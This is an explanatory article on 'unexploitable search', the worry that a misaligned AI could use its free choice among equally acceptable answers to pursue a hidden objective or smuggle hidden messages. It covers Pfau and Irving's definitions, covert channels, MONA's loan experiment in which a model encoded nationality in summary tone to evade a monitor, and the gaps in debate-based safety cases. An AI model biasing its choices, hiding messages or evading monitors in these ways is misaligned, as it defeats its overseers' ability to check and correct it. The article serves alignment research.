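# Unexploitable search: stopping an AI from misusing its choice among acceptable answers

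## Tasks with many acceptable answers

Exploitable search is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. It arises when a task has many good answers. A person or a program can check that an AI model's answer is good, but the model still chooses which good answer to give. A model with a goal of its own could use these choices to advance that goal a little at a time over many requests, while passing every check. It could also use them to leave hidden messages.

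Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving named the problem in *Unexploitable search* (2025). Both then worked at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that studies risks from advanced AI. They use the term "unexploitable search" for a way of finding answers that keeps their quality high and stops the AI from using its choice in either of these ways.

A sum has one right answer, so a model that answers correctly has no choice of answer. Requests for research advice or software can have many acceptable answers. UK AISI's alignment team, in its May 2025 research agenda, expects the number of valid answers to an open-ended request to grow exponentially with the length of the input. A program with ten places where either of two wordings would work has 1,024 correct versions.

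### One question, four sound proposals

Suppose a laboratory asks a model each week which experiment to run next. Before anyone runs the experiment, a senior scientist checks that it is feasible and affordable and that it follows from what the laboratory already knows. This week four proposals, A, B, C and D, would pass with the same mark, and the model has to choose one.

The laboratory's request is an *under-specified task*, one with many acceptable answers. The four proposals make up its *acceptable set*, whose size, N, is 4. A *free parameter* is any choice the check leaves open. This task has only one, the choice among the four proposals. A long piece of code has many, including the variable names and the spacing.

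The scientist's mark is the *visible reward*, the score an answer receives in checking and training. This score can also come from an automated test or from a reward model, a second network trained to predict the marks a human would give, because human marking is slow and expensive. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of open research problems, warns that reward models are imperfect stand-ins which an AI model can learn to game. Exploitable search can happen even without this flaw. In the laboratory example, all four proposals are sound and their marks are accurate, but the marks are also identical, so the visible reward does not determine which proposal the AI picks.

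Suppose proposal D would expose a mistake in the laboratory's earlier work that nobody there suspects, and that every week's acceptable set contains one such revealing experiment. The model always names one of the other three. After a year the laboratory has run 52 sound experiments and still hasn't found the mistake. A uniform random choice each week would have picked the revealing experiment about 13 times, and the chance of never picking it is $(3/4)^{52}$, roughly one in three million. Anyone who counted how often the revealing experiments were chosen would easily notice the pattern, but the laboratory doesn't know to count them because it doesn't suspect the mistake.

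This is a simplified version of Pfau and Irving's example, in which a deceptive model gives sound advice on which experiments to prioritise but systematically leaves out what the researchers have overlooked. They also suggest that a model writing software could choose correct code that makes a later attack easier.

An objection in the comments under the post is that Pfau and Irving's example is a case of sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. If a checker compares an answer that mentions the overlooked issue with one that omits it, the answer that mentions it should win, as long as the checker can recognise the issue once it is pointed out. Omitting the issue would then lower the model's reward, and better comparisons during training could address the problem. Pfau and Irving use "sandbagging" only for underperformance against a well-defined reward, and they hold that the reward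 stays high in their example. A reply in the thread adds that a harmful answer may be easy for a model to find while an argument that would let a human recognise the harm is hard to find.

The commenter seems to be right about any version in which the better answer looks better when compared with the others. This example therefore uses four proposals that tie even when compared side by side. D would expose a mistake, but its text doesn't show that, and it looks like another reasonable experiment.

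### What "misaligned" means here

Here, a *misaligned* model is one whose choices tend toward an outcome that its developers did not intend and would not approve, called its *hidden objective*. The definition does not require malice or assume anything about what goes on inside the model. When Tom Reed asked about motive in a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said he could not draw a precise line between a model that is intrinsically bad and one that is playing a role. He thought a takeover by either would be about equally bad. He did expect a misaligned superintelligence to gather power and preserve itself, since those are useful steps in almost any long plan.

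A model like this can do harm without ever giving a wrong answer. The laboratory's scientist judges answers one at a time, and each is acceptable, but together they may leave certain experiments undone or let small weaknesses accumulate in a body of code. Pfau and Irving present this as a possibility and do not report observing it in a model.

### What training on a reward can correct

In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A bad proposal, such as an experiment the laboratory cannot afford, gets a low score and becomes less likely. But the scores don't distinguish between the acceptable proposals A, B, C and D, so if earlier training left the model with a tendency to avoid D, the reward does nothing to correct it.

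Developers can continue training a model after deployment by scoring its answers as they come in and training it on those scores, which is called *online training*. Paul Christiano (2021) explained in *Low stakes alignment* why this is a powerful remedy in a *low-stakes setting*, where no small number of bad outputs can cause a catastrophe and so only the average behaviour over a long period matters. The model may handle new kinds of question badly for a while, but retraining on those questions corrects it before the errors add up to much.

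Christiano's goal is for the model's total value to fall short of an aligned model's by at most on the order of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$, where ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. This limit grows with T, but the average shortfall it allows per decision approaches zero. If ρk is one unit and constant factors are ignored, the limit is about 10 units over 100 decisions, or 0.1 per decision, and about 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Standard theory gives a bound of this form when the loss function is convex (roughly, a surface with a single valley). Christiano had no proof for neural networks and relied on a heuristic argument that training would behave similarly.

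Christiano's argument assumes that the training signal measures the true value of each decision. He said so explicitly, because he made the low-stakes assumption to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. The laboratory does not have such an objective. It gives all four proposals the same mark, although D is worth more to it than the others, and retraining on 52 identical marks will not change what the model proposes. Christiano also described how things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that humans fail to understand, even in a low-stakes world where big changes are slow and hard to make.

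Pfau and Irving say exploitable search arises in under-specified tasks where each answer is low-stakes, because the model can get away with pursuing an objective across many queries. The same worry applies when a single output could be catastrophic, but they think any method that could rule out every vulnerability in that setting would probably also deal with exploitable search.

### Games, equilibria and entropy

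Much of the work on supervising capable models relies on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In debate, the best-known example, two models argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. Researchers use these games because a player who gains by exposing an error will look for it, so the human doesn't have to find it alone.

An *equilibrium* of a game is a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which each player chooses each move a third of the time. If one player leans toward rock, playing it half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, an opponent who switches to always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses only a quarter. In the laboratory, by contrast, the model loses nothing by leaning away from D. A natural approach is to design a game that penalizes leaning, and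 Pfau and Irving propose a zero-sum game of this general kind.

A proof about an equilibrium, the end point of training, doesn't show that training reaches it. In a talk that predates the post, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) separately required theory to show that the game is safe at equilibrium and experiments to give evidence that a particular training run has come close to it.

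To say how far a model's choices are spread out, researchers use *entropy*. If a model gives answer *i* with probability $p_i$, the entropy of its choice in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

When the model picks each of the four proposals with probability 1/4, the entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. When it always picks A, the entropy is 0. A model that picks A, B and C equally often and never picks D has an entropy of $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. This is much closer to 2 than to 0, yet the model keeps the laboratory's mistake hidden just as reliably as one that always picks A.

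### Where the problem comes from

Pfau described the problem before it had a name. In the talk, dated 23 April 2025, he asked how a developer who queries a model many times could know that the model was not steadily misleading them in one direction, when each response both looked and was reasonable.

The question grew out of how UK AISI chooses research topics. Its alignment team sketches *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe to use in some setting, and looks for the steps that nobody can yet support. The first sketch was about using debate to train models to be honest. It listed four claims that a developer would have to defend: that training taught the models to play the debate game well, that the game rewards correct answers, that the system behaves similarly once it is in use, and that being correct most of the time is enough for safety. The laboratory example casts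 doubt on the last claim, because the model in that example is always correct. The May 2025 agenda therefore listed unexploitable search both as a theoretical problem that needed a formal definition and as an empirical problem with methods to test.

On 30 July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, and included the problem among its research topics. *Computational Complexity Theory*, the project's list of topics for theorists, includes the question of whether one can prove that a system makes no use of its free parameters, meaning that it picks arbitrarily among equally good options. In the companion list on reinforcement learning, UK AISI calls for a protocol that sets an attacking team against a defending one, and for a simple benchmark task that would reveal exploitable-search failures. It listed both under questions on which it knew of no earlier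 work.

It is unclear whether any of the money funded work on exploitable search. The first round drew more than 800 applications and ended with 60 grants, which the government announced in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the 60 projects, none of which is about exploitable search. The closest is a Stanford project on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights in training. It aims to make the solution that training arrives at follow a known probability distribution. Like work on exploitable search, it tries to control a choice among many solutions, but the choice is among trained networks rather than among one network's answers.

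In February 2026, DSIT, the government department responsible, still planned to open a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). UK AISI now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely on the homepage of *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to make other academic grants. Pfau and Irving are both on the founding team of Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research. The areas it has named as promising include scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems whose work humans cannot easily judge) and game theory. The list does not name unexploitable search, but it could fall under either area.

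## What it means to exploit the choice

The laboratory's model exploits its choice by never naming proposal D. A developer who wants to train this tendency away needs a test that also covers other tasks and hidden objectives. *Unexploitable search* offers two definitions that could each serve as such a test.

### One setting, two definitions

An input *x* is a request, such as this week's question about experiments, and an output *y* is an answer to it. The visible reward R(x, y) is a number between 0 and 1. Requests follow some probability distribution μ. An agent A turns each request into an answer A(x), so its average reward is

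$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x,A(x))\right].$$

Pfau and Irving don't hold the agent to the highest reward that any answer could earn, because usually no efficient method will find that answer. (Nobody can compute the best research proposal there is.) They compare it with A\*, an efficient agent whose average reward is close to the best achievable, and require it to come within a small margin ε:

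$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x,A(x))\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\left[R(x,A^*(x))\right]-\varepsilon.$$

An agent that meets this condition can still exploit its choice in two ways. One is to pick answers that raise its hidden objective, written here as a second reward, S. For the laboratory, let S be 0 when the answer is the week's revealing experiment and 1 otherwise. The model that always avoids that experiment has an average S of 1, a uniform random choice has an average of 0.75, and their visible rewards are identical. Pfau and Irving ask for a limit on the probability of scoring highly on S, but they don't define "highly". The score of a random pick from the acceptable set is a natural baseline, because even an agent that chooses at random gets some score on S.

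The agent can also use its answers to carry hidden bits, *z*, unrelated to the request. These bits might encode a password that the model saw in another conversation, for an outside accomplice or a later copy of the same model to read. The answer then depends on both the request and the hidden bits, y = A(x, z). The measure of exploitation is the Shannon capacity of the channel from *z* to *y*, which is the largest number of bits per answer that any coding scheme can reliably transmit.

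Pfau and Irving are looking for a game whose approximate equilibria block one of these uses and keep the average visible reward within ε of A\*.

The margin itself gives a misaligned model some room to misbehave. With ε = 0.01, an agent could match A\* on 99 of 100 requests and give a worthless answer to the one where failing would have the effect it wants. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random, but warns that a sufficiently advanced model might control where they occur. Exploitable search doesn't depend on the margin, though, because the laboratory's four proposals still tie when ε is zero.

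### A thousand small choices

Suppose a model that writes software meets 1,000 places where either of two wordings would work, and in each place one of them serves S a little better. An adversarial chooser takes that wording 1,000 times. Someone tossing a fair coin takes it about 500 times, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can push the count. For *n* independent fair choices, the probability that the share serving S reaches 1/2 + *t* is at most

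$$e^{-2nt^2}.$$

A 60% tilt means *t* = 0.1. The exponent is then 2 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 20, and $e^{-20}$ is about 2 in a billion. (The exact probability is lower still, roughly 1.4 in ten billion.)

A given lean is more likely to arise by chance when there are fewer choices. A fair coin lands heads at least 60% of the time in about a quarter of 20-toss runs, but in only about 3% of 100-toss runs. A reviewer who finds a slight lean in one short program has therefore learned almost nothing, even if they knew which lean to look for.

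Hoeffding's inequality applies only to independent choices. If a model tosses one coin and follows it in all 1,000 places, each choice is exactly fair on its own, but half of the time all of them serve S. The randomness therefore has to be fresh for every task. One comment defending the proposal under *Unexploitable search* treats this as a safety requirement in its own right. On this view, every answer may benefit some side objective, as long as the model has a hard time finding vulnerabilities that all serve the same one.

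Harm doesn't always grow in proportion to the count, either. Suppose ten wordings together leave a way in for an attacker, but any nine of them leave none. Ten fair coin tosses would produce the full set with probability 1/1,024, while a deliberate chooser would produce it every time. Another comment in the thread describes overseers who could be vulnerable to this. They can identify any single catastrophic step but not a setup that spans many steps, perhaps because no one overseer can take in all the earlier actions.

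### Answers that carry a message

If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice among them can carry up to $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits. The sender and the reader agree on a numbering from 0 to 1,023, and the sender picks the answer whose number encodes the message. Answer 700, for example, stands for 1010111100. If the answer is a program with ten places where either of two wordings works, each place can carry one bit, and the reader doesn't need a numbered list. A hundred such programs, all correct, can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is enough for a password and a short instruction.

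The capacity is zero when the answer doesn't depend on *z*. Fair random choice achieves this, but an even spread of answers doesn't prove that the capacity is zero, because answers chosen to encode an encrypted message are spread just as evenly.

In an online comment, Irving roughly estimated how small a developer could make the capacity in practice. He was replying to the idea of limiting an AI in a sealed box to a couple of hidden bits a day. He expected computing time to grow without bound as the permitted leakage, δ, approaches zero, because methods of this kind usually multiply computing time by a factor like log(1/δ). Limiting the leak to about a bit per sentence seemed feasible to him, and 1,000 sentences would then leak 1,000 bits. He wrote that one might be able to guarantee "not 1GB", but nothing smaller.

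A gigabyte is 8 billion bits. A guarantee at that level would stop a model from smuggling out the weights of a large network, but not a password. Irving gave no calculation, and the multiplier alone doesn't explain his pessimism, since cutting δ from 1/2 to about 1/1,000 raises log₂(1/δ) only from 1 to 10. The problem may be the size of the quantity it multiplies.

### A fixed objective needs no message

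Pfau and Irving care mostly about hidden objectives. Their definition of that case has the drawback of introducing S, a new object that the developer can't write down. The channel definition doesn't need S. They call the hidden-objective definition "roughly" a corollary of the channel definition, because a model that can't use its answers as a high-capacity channel will have difficulty optimising any other function through them.

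The laboratory's model is a counterexample. It avoids the revealing experiment every week, whatever *z* is, so its answers carry no information about *z* and the capacity is zero. Its average S is 1, the highest possible.

The claim does hold for an objective that someone draws at random, and a result from statistics shows why. When an analyst reports the most striking of many statistics from a data set, the reported value tends to overstate the truth because of how the analyst selected it. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, control this bias by limiting the mutual information between the data's statistics and the analyst's selection, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Their method works even if nobody can fully describe how the analyst chooses, just as a developer can't fully describe how a model chooses.

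Now put the model in the analyst's place, with answers for statistics and scores on S for their values. Suppose S is random, its scores lie between 0 and 1, and no answer has an advantage before the draw. If the model's answer carries *I* bits about S, its expected score can exceed that of a blind choice by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,I}\;\approx\;0.59\sqrt{I}.$$

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two options S rewards. A model that knows the result gains 0.5 over a blind choice, and its answer reveals one bit about the result. This gain is below the limit of 0.59. If the answer may carry only 0.01 bits, the limit falls to about 0.06. The limit scales with the square root of the leakage, so cutting the leakage a hundredfold lowers the limit only tenfold.

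The corollary doesn't cover a fixed S because there is no draw, and answers can't carry information about something that never varies. One could try to extend the corollary to this case by letting *z* stand for the hidden objective. The developer would treat the model as one of many that training might have produced, each with its own S, and ask whether their answers differ. This seems the most charitable reading, though Pfau and Irving don't spell it out. It would still miss any habit that all those models share. If they all avoid the revealing experiment, their answers don't differ, and the laboratory never runs it. Shared habits are quite plausible, given Irving's view that gathering power is a useful step in almost any long plan.

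To protect against hidden objectives, the developer also has to limit leakage in each answer separately, not just in total. Suppose *z* is a single bit that selects one of two hidden objectives, and the model follows that selection on 1,000 tasks. The answers together reveal only one bit, because each repeats the same bit, but the model pursues the selected objective 1,000 times. With a total allowance of ten bits, the model could select among 1,024 objectives and fully pursue the one it selected.

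### When one bit is enough

A low capacity can also fail to protect against messages, even though capacity measures how much they can carry. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues this in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, starting from a computer security problem that Lampson posed in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, which does some work and issues a bill. The program's owner has to see the bill but must not see the data. The program could leak some of the data by encoding it in the exact amount it charges. Lampson advised finding such covert channels and closing them, for example by having the customer write the bill and the owner accept or reject it. Where a channel can't be closed, he suggested reducing its capacity as far as the work permits.

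Schroeder de Witt begins with a channel that can't be closed. The customer can't inspect or run the proprietary program that calculates the bill, and can judge only whether a bill is roughly plausible, not whether the exact amount is right. The laboratory's scientist is in much the same position, and can judge whether an answer is acceptable but not how a free parameter was chosen. The customer's only guarantee is that the owner learns at most the channel's capacity times the number of messages.

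Then he makes the program and its owner strategic. Both can reason, and both know enough about the world to settle on the same focal points, or options that stand out, without discussing them. Suppose one damaging fact about the customer stands out, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The program only has to send yes or no, which in the limit takes a single bit, because the owner already knows which fact it is reporting. Cutting the channel from 10,000 bits to one would therefore reduce the leakage ten-thousandfold without reducing the worst harm.

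Schroeder de Witt presents this as an argument, without a theorem, and calls it a reinterpretation of confinement. He grants that other researchers already measure leaks by their value to an adversary, and that Aumann's 1974 work on correlated equilibria had shown how a small signal can select one joint outcome among many. He adds a warning about an inference that is often left unstated in security arguments, that if little information gets out, little harm can follow.

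By his account, that step is sound if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or if the remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact. Ordinary capacity cuts often meet the third condition when the harm is spread over many bits of a record. It is much harder to meet when the harm depends on one yes-or-no fact, because a fact that is true of 1 customer in 100 has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits.

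Even this threshold looks too loose. With a channel capacity of 0.1 bits, an owner can guess a yes-or-no fact with even odds correctly about 68% of the time, although the fact's entropy is ten times the capacity. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt asks for a channel that carries almost no information about the fact, and that stricter requirement seems right.

How well current models fit the assumptions is an empirical question. The note cites studies in which language models reliably converge on salient conventions in coordination games, and others in which simple hidden messages emerged under training pressure. Some of this evidence is preliminary, and some was unpublished when the note was written. Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as models become more capable, because better planning and coding help agents build channels and agree on what to send. A more capable overseer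 mostly gets better at monitoring and capacity reduction, but the connection between these and harm is the point in dispute.

The phrase "high-capacity" is the weak point of the supposed corollary when it is applied to exploitable search. The thousand bits that Irving thought might leak could report a thousand yes-or-no facts, and one bit could tell a later copy of a model which of two plans to carry out. But the note's mechanism needs a sender and a receiver who share some background, while the laboratory's model, with its fixed S, needs no receiver.

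### Reward hacking and MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it. Read literally, this also covers the laboratory's model, but training affects the two cases differently. In a typical reward hack, the undesired behaviour earns more reward than the intended behaviour, so reinforcement learning pushes the model toward it. In exploitable search, both behaviours earn the same reward, so something other than a difference in reward has to push the model toward the undesired one. The usual fix for a reward hack is to correct the reward, which presupposes that the reward is wrong. UK AISI lists reward hacking, exploitable search and sandbagging as three separate research problems.

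A more closely related idea is multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind use this term for an undesired strategy whose high total reward depends on at least two steps, all of them necessary and none sufficient alone. One of their experiments also happens to show that free parameters can carry a message.

The researchers had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, review synthetic loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model avoided the monitor's penalties and still scored higher than should have been possible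 without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, and an English teacher with the same figures as having very little disposable income. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply.

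Each summary looked acceptable to the monitor, and its wording carried a hidden bit, so this case comes close to Pfau and Irving's channel definition. The fit isn't exact, because nationality was part of the input and so was not independent of *x*. More importantly, the hidden bit raised the reward that training was maximising, which is how the model came to learn the code.

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that payment. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus the rewards that the model can expect later. MONA chooses an action *a* in a situation *s* to maximise only

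$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with what comes next. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing what actually comes next. In the loan task, the step that writes the summary no longer earns anything when the later decision turns out well, so encoding the nationality brings no gain. The model that Farquhar and colleagues trained this way scored about as well as anyone could without the nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to it. The protection depends on how the overseer forms the estimate. When the researchers ran a frozen model to the end of the task and used its result as the approval, the encoding came back.

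MONA would not help the laboratory, because its overseer has no reason to approve of D more than of A, B or C, so the tie remains. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. A model in which developers have instilled a "character" may pursue hacks that its training never directly encouraged, and exploitable search starts from a model with an aim of its own. Randomness would not prevent multi-step hacks, because they are among the highest-scoring strategies and a random choice among high scorers would keep selecting them. Pfau and Irving say in a footnote that the two problems overlap but the solutions differ, since MONA uses myopic reward and they use randomness.

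### Single catastrophic outputs

The calculation with 1,000 wordings assumes that harm builds up over many answers. If a single answer can cause a catastrophe, a misaligned model can do harm without any pattern across its answers, and fair random choice is much weaker protection. Suppose 1 acceptable answer in 1,024 is catastrophic. A random choice has about a 0.1% chance of picking it on any one task, but a 62% chance of picking it at least once over 1,000 such tasks.

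The discussion under *Unexploitable search* treats this as the strictest level of safety, at which the total probability of serving any harmful side objective has to be low. The commenter who sets out the levels defends the proposal but doubts that it would reach this level for backdoors in code. For settings where a single dishonest output is dangerous, UK AISI's agenda mentions the simple approach of averaging over a large number of outputs so that nobody acts on just one. That could work for a forecast or a yes-or-no judgement, but it is less clear what averaging programs would mean.

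## Why honesty at equilibrium does not decide which answer is chosen

Irving and colleagues proposed debate, the training game behind UK AISI's first safety case sketch, in 2018. A judge who couldn't assess an answer alone may be able to after hearing the strongest objections to it, and training rewards the model that made the better case.

A hard question can lead to a tree of arguments and counterarguments far too large for any judge to read, so the debaters follow a single path through it. One breaks its case into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to settle. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, compare this to Go, where a single game is evidence of who the better player is even though it follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves.

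### What the debate theorems promise

Following a single path works only if the opponent can find the weak claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) uses prime numbers to show how this can fail. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater splits this into 1,000 smaller claims, each stating that no factor lies in a particular range below the number's square root. Exactly one of them is false. The opponent can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so it knows one of the claims is false. But to identify which one, it would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If it guesses, it will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, one with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

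In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer has to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its case into claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. In the example, the estimator can give all 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%, which implies one false claim on average. To improve on these estimates, the prover would have to identify the false claim, which it can't do either.

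According to UK AISI, the theorems for this protocol show that at equilibrium the prover's claims are correct most of the time. The result holds only if the computation that the debate stands in for is *stable*, which means that small changes in the probabilities don't change its outcome. The proof that a good enough estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The theorems guarantee nothing for problems that have no perfect answer. The laboratory has the opposite difficulty, because its question has four good answers.

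The theorems are about yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. Such a question has one correct answer, so a model that answers it correctly has no choice to exploit. For an open-ended task, a developer has to let the model write an answer first and then hold a debate on a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it is true. The model has therefore already chosen its answer before the debate begins. If the laboratory held a debate on whether this week's proposal was sound, the correct verdict would be yes whether the model had proposed A, B, C or D.

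### The safety case

Buhl and colleagues apply debate to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Staff send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and does what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre. The company uses debate to score the agent's individual actions, both in training and in use, and keeps retraining the agent on those scores. The finished paper goes through a stricter check. A copy of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true every time.

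Stated more exactly, the four claims that the developer would have to defend are:

1. Training has brought the models close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, where neither could gain much by switching to any other policy.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the agent's error rate is below a certain limit.
3. Online training keeps the error rate from drifting past a slightly higher limit while the agent is in use.
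4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

UK AISI summarised the sketch more compactly in a version published on an online forum. Debate would give the developer a reward that matches what it wants, provided that human judgements are good enough and the models neither hold back in training nor win with obfuscated arguments. Online training would then keep the model close enough to that reward, as long as the stakes are low. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. But even if someone fully established the first three claims, exploitable search would remain a problem.

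Honesty does not decide which correct answer a model chooses, because Buhl and colleagues define honesty as outputting correct answers. By that definition, the laboratory's model is perfectly honest. UK AISI has also asked theorists for a definition weaker than correctness, so that a debate could return a model's genuine best guess when certainty is impossible. Its first suggestion is, roughly, that the prover should have no way, within its abilities, to tell correct runs of the computation from incorrect ones much better than chance. This would help with a model that knows it is wrong, but the laboratory's model is never wrong, so it would presumably pass.

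### The gap, premise by premise

The argument that a theorem about equilibrium leaves the choice open has four premises:

- The theorem limits the share of the agent's outputs that are wrong.
- An under-specified task has many outputs that are not wrong.
- All of these outputs earn the same reward.
- A policy fails to be part of an equilibrium only if the player could earn more by changing it.

It follows that any rule for choosing among the correct outputs is compatible with equilibrium. Suppose each of N acceptable answers earns the reward *r*, and the model gives answer *i* with probability $p_i$. Its expected reward is

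$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,r = r,$$

whatever the probabilities are. A model that always names A earns *r*, and so does one that chooses at random or one that never names D. If the laboratory's model fixed its choices for a whole year in advance, it would have $4^{52}$ possible schedules, about 2 × 10³¹, and they would all earn the same. Random choice is compatible with equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't stand in the way of a safe policy. It just doesn't favour one.

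A debate opponent is rewarded for exposing false claims, so it can't punish a model for favoring other answers over D the way a rock-paper-scissors player can punish an opponent for favoring rock. Even if it predicts that the model will name A, the prediction doesn't help, because nothing is wrong with A.

Real training would reach an approximate equilibrium at best, in which a player might still gain up to some margin ε by changing its policy. This gives the model more answers to choose from. Suppose four proposals score 0.95 and another twelve score between 0.94 and 0.95. At an exact equilibrium, the model has to choose among the top four. With ε = 0.01, it can choose freely among all 16, so its choice can carry four bits instead of two. The margin can also let the model ignore a real difference in reward. If the judge gives D 0.95 and gives A, B and C 0.945, a model that avoids D every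 week loses only 0.005 on average, which is half of what the margin allows.

### Exploration hacking is a different failure

Buhl and colleagues regard *exploration hacking* as the main threat to their first claim. In exploration hacking, a model avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a certain kind of strong counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. Training would then converge without reaching the equilibrium the theorem describes.

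To rule this out, the developer needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to provide a robust one, but Buhl and colleagues list some ideas. The developer could freeze one player and train its opponent further. If the frozen player's reward barely falls, that is evidence that the opponent had not left much better strategies untried. The developer could also draw many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward a search of that size should find.

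Buhl and colleagues like this approach partly because it doesn't require a definition of scheming. The developer only has to show that the model isn't giving up substantial reward. For the same reason, an exploration guarantee can't detect exploitable search. The laboratory's model gives up no reward, so it would pass even a perfect test of this kind.

### Ten errors in 10,000 actions

To support the fourth claim, that a low error rate is enough for safety, the developer estimates how many actions the agent takes in one run, what share of them are wrong, and how many bad actions it would need to sabotage the research. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1%, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is 10, well below the 50 needed. If errors occur independently, the chance of 50 or more in one run is about 2 in 10¹⁹.

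Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the reward signal fails, so they assume that every error does as much harm as it could, as if a competent adversary had placed it. That is a cautious assumption about how much each error matters, but the calculation also depends on how the errors are spread over time. An agent that makes 50 errors in one run and none in the next four still averages 10 per run. By Markov's inequality, that average guarantees only that at most one run in five reaches 50 errors. The limit on errors therefore has to hold within each run, and whether it does depends on how quickly retraining can interrupt a burst of them.

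A stricter limit on errors would still not cover the other 9,990 actions. They are correct, so they don't count toward the 50, whatever the agent's reason for choosing them. Many would also involve a free parameter, such as which experiment to run first or which of two sound methods to use. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 two-way choices, a 60% tilt toward a hidden objective was enough to rule out luck. An agent could tilt thousands of choices in a single run, even to 100%, without making an error.

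The same omission affects a second version of the argument, which Buhl and colleagues give in a footnote. It replaces the threshold with a limit on lost value, on the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho e T,$$

where *e* is the error rate at equilibrium and the other symbols are those of Christiano's limit: ρ for the most that one decision can matter, *k* for the delay before retraining, and *T* for the number of decisions. The part with the square root is Christiano's, and the rest is the cost of the errors that remain after training. If ρ and *k* are both 1 and *e* is 0.001, the limit after 10,000 decisions is 100 + 10 units. After a million decisions it is 1,000 + 1,000, and from then on the remaining errors make up most of it.

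The laboratory can lose value even when the model makes no errors. Suppose the revealing experiment is worth *v* more than each of the others. A random chooser would pick it about 13 times a year, so compared with random choice, the laboratory loses about 13*v* each year if the model never picks it. This loss grows in proportion to *T*, as the loss from errors does, but the formula does not include it because *e* is zero. The formula limits the loss of value only if correctness is all that makes an answer valuable.

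### What resetting the datacentre achieves

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote about the check on finished papers. They say that debates over whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but subtly misleading, or a poor framing of the results. Debating the agent's individual actions should help somewhat, but they think other methods might be needed for "individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful errors", and say they are working on unexploitable search for this purpose. "Errors" is an awkward word here because the sketch's own definition makes a true but misleading claim a correct output, which is why the calculation doesn't count it.

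They also list two relevant *defeaters*, which in a safety case are possibilities that would undermine the evidence if they were real. First, an agent could sabotage research slowly, with statements that are misleading but not technically false. Second, separate runs could coordinate. An agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might arrive at the same plan without communicating because they reason in the same way.

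The reset is the sketch's main defence against slow sabotage. It deletes the agent's notes, files and unfinished work, so the agent can't prepare something in one run and complete it in the next. The error calculation also depends on the reset, because without it five runs with ten errors each would reach the threshold of 50.

Resetting the model's memory does not remove a tendency in its weights. The laboratory's model doesn't need to remember last week's answer to avoid the revealing experiment this week. Staff could wipe its memory 52 times a year and get the same 52 choices. The reset may not stop hidden messages either, because the papers leave the datacentre. If staff include last month's paper in this month's question, they return any message hidden in it to the model.

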